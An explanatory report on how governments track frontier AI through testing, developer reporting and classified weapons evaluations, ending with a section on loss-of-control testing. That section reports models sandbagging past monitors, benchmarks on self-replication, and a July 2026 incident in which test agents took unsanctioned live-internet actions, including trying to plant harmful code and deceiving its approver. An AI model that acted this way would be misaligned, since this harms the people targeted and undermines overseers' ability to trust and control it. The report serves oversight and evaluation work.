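# How governments track frontier AI: classified testing, reporting by developers, and early warning of capability jumps

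## What a government needs to know about frontier AI, and why it can miss it

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached so far. A small number of companies build them, chiefly in the United States and China, and governments have to judge what these models can do while the answer keeps changing. The term for the knowledge they are after is situational awareness: a government's up-to-date picture of what frontier AI can do, who has it and where it is heading. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own situation, which is a different subject.)

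A government can be well informed about today's AI models without regulation, oversight or forecasting. Regulation imposes duties on developers, such as publishing a safety plan. Oversight checks that developers carry out those duties, and forecasting concerns models that nobody has built yet. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that when the US Commerce Department reshaped its AI testing centre in 2025, it criticized regulation "under the guise of national security" and also said the centre would evaluate commercial AI systems. In practice, regulation and awareness can overlap, because a duty to report to the government is regulation that also keeps the government informed.

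An official who briefs a minister on frontier AI needs answers to four questions:

- What can the best models do, including models that no customer has seen?
- Who holds them, and how well do the holders guard the weights? (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it.)
- How fast is capability rising?
- What do rival states have?

Some of these are already official tasks. The testing centre's focus areas include tracking the competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to March 2026 slides from NIST (2026), the US standards institute that houses the centre.

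Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and releases it to customers on 1 July. In between, its staff use the model for programming, security reviews and AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only the organisation that developed a system can use it. The paper gives the real example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for about six months before the public did. How much could a government have known in those six months, and from what sources?

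### The four sources

The most direct source of information is a test that the government runs itself. Evaluators obtain a model, set it tasks such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and record how far it gets. In Britain the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this work. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. The American centre was also called an AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 NIST has called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the two terms mean the same thing in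 law for now.

Government evaluators can test models before they are released. CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. But evaluators need the developer to hand the model over, and the agreements are voluntary. In the example, testing could start on 2 January, in mid-June, or not at all before the launch.

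Developers' reports cover things that tests can't reveal, such as which employees have access to a model, what it may do on the company's servers, and how much of the company's research it does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. California, for example, now requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, so a first summary might arrive at the end of March. Developers write these summaries themselves, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law gives them wide discretion over what to include.

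Anyone can follow the public trends without permission: scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), research papers, and spending on chips and data centres. These trends are the best guide to how fast AI is advancing, and they can even give notice of a model before it exists. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) observes that a language model's potential impact, good or bad, rises with the computing power used to build it, so an analyst who knows where the large computers are has some idea of who will soon have a strong model. Such an analyst might have noticed the developer's purchases the year before, but from January to June the developer's latest public score is for its previous model.

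Secret intelligence means intercepted messages, human sources and satellite pictures. Agencies use it mainly on foreign states, and it may be a government's only source on a foreign programme that publishes nothing. The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for US signals intelligence and for defending national security systems. It also has a role in domestic testing, through the classified threshold for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the agencies. President Trump also made him his "AI czar" in October 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If the developer in the example is a domestic company, the agencies would add little about the model itself, though they might learn that a foreign service was trying to steal it.

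| Source | January | End of March | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Detailed capability, if the developer hands the model over; otherwise nothing | The same, and perhaps a newer version | Capability of the version on sale |
| Developer's reports | Nothing, unless an incident triggers a report | First periodic summary of risks from internal use | Launch documents |
| Public trends | Size of the developer's computing resources; scores of its previous model | Possibly leaks and boasts | The model's scores, six months late |
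| Secret intelligence | Little on a domestic model; possibly the existence of a foreign one | Possibly attempts at theft | A check on what foreign developers claim |

For a foreign developer, the first two rows are likely to stay empty until launch. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but NIST notes that Z.ai had already published the weights on 16 June 2026, so anyone could have assessed it by then.

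### The companies hold the information

The argument for government monitoring has three premises: private companies hold the information, the models they release lag behind the ones they use themselves, and a government that learns late has fewer options left. Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, made the general case in 2021. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) develops the third premise most fully. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and mainly studies how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development. Most of the work on the lag between internal and released models is by other writers, from 2025 on.

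Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments lack detailed and timely information about AI, and that convening experts whenever a problem comes up is too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes caught policymakers off guard, although researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for well over a decade. Whittlestone and Clark therefore argue that governments should measure AI, gathering information that reduces their uncertainty about it, and then monitor it by repeating the measurements to detect changes. One precedent is NIST's 2019 test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups.

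Much of this information is already public. Whittlestone and Clark complained in 2021 that governments made no systematic use of publicly available papers, datasets and benchmark scores. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that, because so few firms build frontier systems, the law can follow their development fairly well without a massive increase in state capacity. Officials can therefore identify which firms to ask, but they can still miss a model. In January, an official could have named the developer and counted its data centres without knowing that the model existed.

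Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why. Outsiders can learn about a released system even if the company doesn't cooperate, because users report problems, researchers analyse it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. A system used only inside the company produces none of this evidence, and regulators have no reliable way of their own to find out that it exists. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, since regulators need information to oversee these systems but can only compel companies to provide it if oversight is already in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that policymakers know little about how companies develop, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, especially those in internal use, although trade secrets justify some of the secrecy. For a government watching the developer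 in the example, the reply is therefore good from July onwards but poor for the half-year before.

### Internal models run ahead of released ones

How far ahead is harder to say, since the companies rarely publish the dates. Besides GPT-4, Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee who told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use from 24 February 2026, according to Delaney and colleagues, and the company announced it on 7 April, exactly six weeks later. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds signs of internal use before release for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as well. (Whether the EU's AI Act covers such use at all is, on his reading, an open question.)

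Delaney and colleagues think that the internal period has become shorter, and cite GPT-5, which contractors tested for safety for three weeks. But their footnote shows that three weeks is how long METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access before the launch. OpenAI's staff may have had the model for much longer, which weakens the example. Six months is at the long end of the known cases, but there are few of them.

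Companies have reasons both to keep a model that speeds up AI research internal and to release it. Such a model is worth a great deal to its owner, and selling access lets competitors learn from its outputs. But companies need revenue, and leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting make secrecy harder. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with people in the field, 20 of whom gave a clear view on what companies would do with models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are the opinions of a small but fairly well-placed group.

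Even after a release, outsiders may not have access to what the developer's staff use. One of the interviewees expected companies to hold back the full model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give the model access to company code and computing that no customer would get. The model also changes during internal use, because the developer does not have to freeze a version for customers. Testers who bought access in July could be examining a weaker model than the one staff had been using in March.

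If that is so, a government that wants to know about internal models has to look inside companies. Critics' best argument against this is that monitoring may grow into control. Whittlestone and Clark were aware of that risk, and in a footnote they ruled out privileged access to corporate information and limited governments to what an ordinary customer could learn. Under that rule, the government in the example finds out in July. Later writers have dropped the restriction. Barnett wants mandatory reporting of capabilities and protection for whistleblowers, and lists resident inspectors, as in nuclear regulation, as a further option. Kwon and Casper also draw on nuclear regulation, and on drug regulation, where companies hand over trial protocols before testing begins. But nuclear and drug regulators get information early largely because nobody may operate a reactor or sell a drug without their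 permission, so these comparisons support the critics about as much as they support Kwon and Casper.

Barnett writes that the infrastructure for steering or slowing AI development is largely the same as the infrastructure for halting it. The American testing centre is part of the Commerce Department, which temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The newspaper traces the restrictions to a dispute involving the Pentagon and does not mention test results, so the case does not prove that monitoring led to control, but it does show that the same department can do both.

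Whittlestone and Clark answer that ignorance produces worse control. A government that sees a problem early can use lighter tools than regulation, while one surprised by a new system is prone to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". There is also some evidence that outsiders can inspect AI companies without any power to punish them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to much non-public information. Any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. They could also redact whatever they liked about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only where it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. Such access lasts only as long as the companies want it to. The fear of control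 seems well founded, but it is a better argument for separating the people who measure from the people who sanction than for going without measurements.

### Late knowledge removes options

Barnett argues that a government can prevent the use of a dangerous model much more easily before it is trained than afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all.

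Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a model that does, or be modified to do either. Suppose the model in the example is of this kind. By July the developer has had six months to use it to design its successor. If the developer then publishes the weights, no government can recall them. Barnett lists 15 developments that would take away governments' option of restraint. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. One of the first five is the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, whether or not it is released, so even a perfect test on 2 January would be too late to preserve the option Barnett cares about most. Only information from before or during training would come early enough, and it has to come from the developer, from tracking chips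 and data centres, or from spies.

Learning about a new model late can hurt a government even if it does not want to restrain AI. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners, and in April had no plans to release it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An agency that protects government networks would have wanted to start looking for those flaws in February, and if it first heard of the model from the announcement, it lost six weeks.

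Early knowledge is only useful if officials can interpret it, and they may misread technical data. For example, testers might report that a model fails a benchmark, and a minister might be reassured even though the benchmark was a bad one. Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments do the measurement themselves. A government that does so acquires staff who understand the results and can advise other departments, and the results are more likely to fit the decisions policymakers face. Whittlestone and Clark also warn that a measurement body could be disconnected from the right parts of government, and they suggest starting with small pilot projects that meet a clear policy need.

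That addresses officials' lack of expertise, but it does less about the state of the science, which limits experts too. Barnett himself writes that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, that it is hard to infer a level of risk from a score, and that there are no clear points of no return, so a government may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. He concludes that governments should act early and conservatively instead of waiting for clearer signals. He still wants them to track capabilities, but on this view they have to make some of the most important decisions before tracking could supply the evidence.

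## Testing models for weapons capabilities in classified settings

To learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a government has to test it on the tasks a weapon-maker would face, and it may have to do so in secret. Classified testing is evaluation in which the tasks, threat information, thresholds or results are state secrets. It covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. Companies and universities openly test models for the same capabilities, so classifying a test needs a justification. Officials usually give one of three reasons: the test depends on secret knowledge, questions stop working once they are published, or the results would help an attacker.

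### When secrecy is justified

Nuclear weapons testing is the clearest case of a model evaluation that depends on secret knowledge. Examiners have to know the right answers to grade a model's responses, and in weapons design those answers are often secret by law. Someone without clearance could mistake a confident but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or overlook a correct detail that looks trivial. Anthropic says it turned to the government because the information is so sensitive that a private company has trouble assessing the risk alone.

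Journals and textbooks contain much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and a beginner's main difficulty may be the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied that difficulty without any secret material, by having novices try to produce a stand-in virus in a Massachusetts laboratory. A government may know which groups are trying to make such weapons and where they get stuck, which outsiders don't know. Chemical weapons are similar but need separate tests because, as a commentary in Time points out, the technical steps are different. In cyber, people learn the skills openly, through courses and competitions, and the secrets are the state's own tools and the weaknesses of its networks.

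The worry about published questions applies to every field. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a question and its answer may end up in the training data, and a later model can then score well from memory. But this only justifies keeping the questions private, which a university can do without a security clearance. Publication matters least for hands-on trials. Hong and colleagues published the success criteria for their tasks, but a model trained on them would still have to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

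Published test results can help attackers most directly in cyber. In 2026 an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems during tests with intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Until engineers repair such systems, a full report of the test would show an attacker where to break in. Nuclear tests have a related problem, because marking an answer as correct confirms it. In biology, an account of where novices fail could help a malicious reader, so an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of Hong and colleagues' study before authorising publication. A total score reveals much less. UK AISI publishes how often each model completes a simulated network attack, which tells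 an attacker at most which model to choose.

| Field | What needs secrecy | Where open testing suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Correct answers on weapons design; detailed results | General physics and reactor engineering; whether a filter catches plainly harmful requests |
| Biological | Intelligence on who is trying and what they lack; detailed results for dangerous agents | Private question sets; laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins |
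| Chemical | The same as for biological weapons | Private question sets on general chemistry; whether the model refuses harmful requests |
| Cyber | Weaknesses in real systems; the state's own tools | Practice tasks and simulated networks |

Only testing models for nuclear weapons capabilities has to be secret from beginning to end. Cyber testing needs secrecy when it involves real systems. For biological and chemical weapons, secrecy is useful mainly at the start, when evaluators decide which actors to worry about, and at the end, when they decide what to publish. But secrecy keeps outside scientists from finding mistakes in the tests, and developers can't fix weaknesses they aren't told about.

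### Who tests what in the United States

President Biden's administration divided up the work in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum, known as NSM-25, split testing roughly along the line of secrecy:

- The AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department, the forerunner of CAISI and CAISSI, led voluntary unclassified testing before release. It covered cyber, biological and chemical risks and the ability of models to act on their own. Within 180 days it had to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models, if companies cooperated.
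- The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, had the same 120 days to work towards tests for nuclear and radiological risks, with facilities that could handle secret design data. Within 180 days the department had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after NNSA received it.
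- For chemical and biological weapons, the Energy Department, Homeland Security and the Institute had 210 days to agree on a plan for classified tests. The Energy Department then had until day 270 to set up a pilot project.

Chemical and biological testing was the least advanced, although Homeland Security had delivered a report on AI and these weapons to the White House in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). One difficulty is diplomatic, because a secret government laboratory could easily attract suspicion that it is developing offensive weapons. The plan therefore had to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the tests that way.

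The memorandum also gave agencies 30 days to share finished results with the Institute, as far as classification rules allowed. The Institute was the main channel for telling a developer that its model could seriously harm public safety. Both the Institute and the Energy Department had to report to the President at least once a year. Using one main channel was sensible because a company would hear from one office instead of five. The weakness was that the Institute did unclassified work, while some of the most serious findings would be classified.

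All these deadlines fell after Biden left office, the earliest on 21 February 2025. President Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration called NSM-25 outdated and complained that it had burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The rescission also ended the memorandum's testing assignments, although none of these complaints concerned weapons testing.

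NSPM-11 does provide for some testing. It gave the NSA, acting for the Secretary of War, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security, at whatever level of classification was appropriate. Agencies must also plan a test range, if Congress provides the money, and may hold joint exercises with willing companies in which experts attack AI systems to find their faults. Most of this serves a different purpose from the 2024 tests. Officials want to know whether soldiers and analysts can rely on an AI system, while NSM-25 was also concerned with what a terrorist could do with one.

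The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical risks from commercial models, so it names no agency to test for them, though a classified annex may. Cyber is better covered. Three days earlier, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had ordered a classified benchmark and left the NSA's director to set the threshold. The Commerce Department's centre also still had agreements with developers that allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An agency can therefore still test for nuclear risk if a developer is willing, but the public order that required it to test and to report its findings to the President is no longer in force.

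### The nuclear tests of Claude

The longest-running public example of classified testing for weapons capabilities is the partnership between Anthropic and NNSA, which began in April 2024, before either memorandum. By that November, NNSA's specialists were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic working with US Department of Energy's nuclear specialists* (2024). They worked in a secure environment for a year. Anthropic's account of the partnership includes no figures on the models' nuclear knowledge or how much they could have helped anyone.

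The published figures describe a filter that came out of the tests. From their red-teaming, NNSA staff listed signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, and announced it in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports.

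NNSA and Anthropic couldn't share their best test material with each other because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They instead used more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections. In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right.

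These figures are good, but the test included too few harmless prompts to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves only about 80 harmless ones among 300. With no false alarms in 80 tries, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

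In real traffic the proportions are reversed. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects is harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running, for instance when news from the Middle East led many users to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as discussion of current events. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was switched on.

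For a government trying to understand a model, the filter is a by-product. It protects users of one company's service and would offer no protection if someone stole the model's weights. But the partnership did solve a practical problem with every classified test, which is that a developer without clearance cannot use secret results. NNSA identified some of its knowledge that it could share with the developer.

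### From the threat model to the model's best effort

A weapons test starts with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, what they want and what they already have. Evaluators can recruit beginners if the threat is a lone beginner, but if it is a state laboratory, they need experts and should look for help with problems that experts can't solve. The commentary in Time criticizes companies for concentrating on one threat model, the lone terrorist with a virus, and neglecting terrorist groups, states and other weapons. The criticism is fair for tests in biology, and it also supports government involvement, because intelligence agencies should know more than AI companies about which threats are real.

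Evaluators cannot run a real attack as a test, so they break it into steps and use a safe task in place of each. For cyberattacks, they have long used small puzzles in which the model must find and exploit one flaw. Mythos Preview solves 73% of UK AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But AISI explains that these puzzles test single skills, while a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines.

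UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model that gets halfway earns a partial score.

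Developers often reduce or remove a model's safeguards before the American centre tests it, because the version that customers use may refuse a dangerous task that the model is able to do. A refusal shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion. Someone who gets round the safeguards, or steals the weights and retrains the model, can still use the capability. NSM-25 went further and had the Energy Department test models both as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is extra training that can make a model better at a particular subject.

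A model that does not refuse a task may still do badly at it if nobody has worked out how to use the model well. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, further training or reduced safeguards. For the simulated network, the evaluators connected the model to a program that let it reason, run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. They gave it standard hacking software and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. That is more than the model's working memory can hold, so the program condensed earlier material during the attempt. An evaluator who skipped any of these steps, or stopped after one million tokens, might have reported that the model was much less capable.

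With this set-up, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. According to AISI, the later version was also the first model to solve a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first network in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still occur by chance in about 26% of such comparisons. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the success on the second network strengthens it. For a threat assessment, the difference between 30% and 60% may not matter much. An attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one success, and a 30% chance on each attempt gives a 97% chance of at least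 one, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defenders.

AISI concludes from the later version that capability can rise noticeably without a new release. If a government tests a model only once, in the month before its launch, the results apply only to that version. A few weeks later, the developer may have a more capable version under the same name.

### Uplift and the human baseline

None of these scores show how much difference the model makes to a person. Instructions that a model gives may be accurate, dangerous and also on the first page of a web search. Evaluators therefore compare people who have the model with people who don't. The difference is called uplift:

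uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

If 5% of beginners complete a task with ordinary internet access and 10% complete it with the model as well, the uplift is five percentage points. The difference matters as well as the ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is also a doubling, but among 1,000 people who try, it adds one success, while the rise from 5% to 10% adds 50.

The second term is easy to leave out. UK AISI's estimate of 20 hours is a kind of human baseline because it indicates how hard the attack is, but it does not measure how many people would succeed with and without the model. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal work for Congress, reported in November 2026 that its investigators had got past the safeguards of four popular AI services, according to MeriTalk (2026). However, IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help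 Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that the office did not run a controlled comparison with ordinary searching.

Hong and colleagues made that comparison in the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, and nobody taught them how to do the work. The main measure was whether a person could complete the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus.

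Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. The models may still have helped, because a simple 95% interval around that difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, and an effect at the top of that range would nearly double the success rate.

How large a trial would have settled the matter? Suppose the evaluators want to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means that if the model makes no difference, they will wrongly announce one in 5% of trials. They also choose 80% power, which means that if the rise is real, they will detect it four times out of five. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

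n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.10. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, for a test that looks for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group and 860 in all, more than five times as many as took part. If each person spent as long in the laboratory as the trial allowed, the total would be 134,000 hours. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group.

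Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed in a companion study expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

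The other results are more favourable to the models but less certain. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI typically multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the figures suggest a modest benefit for beginners in 2025 and make a very large one unlikely.

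Counting the steps each participant completes may be the best way to deal with having too few participants. More people reach an early step than the last one, so differences show up in smaller groups. But a person who gets further and still fails has produced nothing that can do harm. Evaluators have to argue separately that the people who got further would have finished with more time. Hong and colleagues make that argument, but the trial could not test it.

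The trial may also understate what models could do for someone more capable. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined one. The models often gave people wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. However, Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which would make success easier than it is outside the trial. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and it can't serve as one for the models of late 2026.

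### Scoring the test and reporting a failure

Scoring is straightforward when a machine can check the outcome, as on a simulated network, where the model either reaches a milestone or doesn't. When people judge the results, their expectations can influence their judgment. In the Massachusetts trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those of both groups, so the staff assessing them didn't know whose they were. Hong and colleagues also lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial had ended, because the experimental conditions had made the original one too demanding. They made this change before anyone revealed who had been in which group. It would be suspicious if they had known which group it favoured. A classified test needs these precautions at least as much, since no outside reviewer will notice if they are missing.

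The report should then state which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, tools and budget, and how many attempts they made. Ministers need these details too, because the most common finding in weapons testing is that the model failed, and nobody can interpret that finding without them.

A successful test shows that a model can do the task under the test conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with other evaluators or tools. It might also have failed by chance. A model that completes an attack 30% of the time will fail five attempts in a row in about 17% of cases, and a team that made only those five attempts would report that the model couldn't do it. Even if a model fails all ten of ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

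More attempts reduce that uncertainty, but they do not fix poor elicitation. If the evaluators' software loses track of a long attack, it will do so on every attempt. If beginners never think to show the model a photograph, the test will not reveal how well the model can interpret one. Better tools may also arrive after the test, and these can make an old model more capable without any change to its weights.

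Negative results can still be useful evidence, depending on how the test was done. A model's failure is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the capability if the model had no safeguards, the evaluators had fine-tuned it on the subject, and a skilled team with a large budget tried many times. It is weak evidence if an official spent an afternoon with the public version. Readers of the report need to know how the test was done, and NSM-25 provided for this by requiring the yearly reports to the President to assess whether the testing methods were adequate. The public text of NSPM-11 has no such requirement.

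## Testing whether models escape human control

Governments also test for loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its operators' instructions or limits in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. Weapons tests focus on the danger from a person who uses the model, but loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a model trying to solve a hard problem may break into a stranger's computer because the answer might be there. Evaluators therefore have to test what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, as well as what it could do if someone did.

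### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries. For loss of control, the capabilities that matter most are copying itself to another computer, keeping the copy running, and acting without anyone noticing. Propensity is how often a model tries such things without an instruction to do so. A government needs to know both because they multiply:

expected incidents = number of tasks × P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

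If a model carries out a million tasks, tries to get past its limits in one of every 10,000, and succeeds in a tenth of those tries, there will be 100 attempts and 10 incidents. If its successor tries just as rarely but succeeds nine times out of ten, there will be 90 incidents. A government that measured only propensity (how often a model tries) would miss this increase, and one that measured only capability (whether it can succeed) couldn't tell a model that often tries from one that never does.

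Capability and propensity also need different tests. To measure capability, evaluators tell the model what to do and help it do its best. To measure propensity, they have to give it an ordinary task with an unmentioned opportunity to misbehave, since a model that misbehaves on request has only followed instructions.

### Whether a model could copy itself

UK AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to measure the capabilities a model would need to replicate itself. RepliBench divides the process into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. In one task, the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks. The evaluators run the tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and simulate payment and cloud companies where they can.

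The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep it running.

A model's chance of copying itself is probably lower than these scores, because it would have to complete all four stages in a single attempt. If each stage had a 60% chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, the whole process would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A real attempt would also have to go undetected. AISI designed RepliBench mainly to provide evidence that a model can't replicate itself, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't complete the whole process. Success on every task is weaker evidence that a model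 can replicate itself, because it might still fail at the whole process. By summer 2025 the scores were too high to provide much evidence that models couldn't replicate themselves, and stronger models have appeared since.

There is less evidence on whether models can act without being detected. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms. A router fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test shows that these models can break into difficult systems, but not whether they could do so while a competent security team was watching.

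A model could also hide its abilities by scoring badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, although its monitor might miss a model that never wrote down its intention.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

AISI got its most striking evidence on propensity by accident, while testing capability. In July 2026, its evaluators had seven models attack two simulated networks to compare an existing network with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) tried to get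 harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

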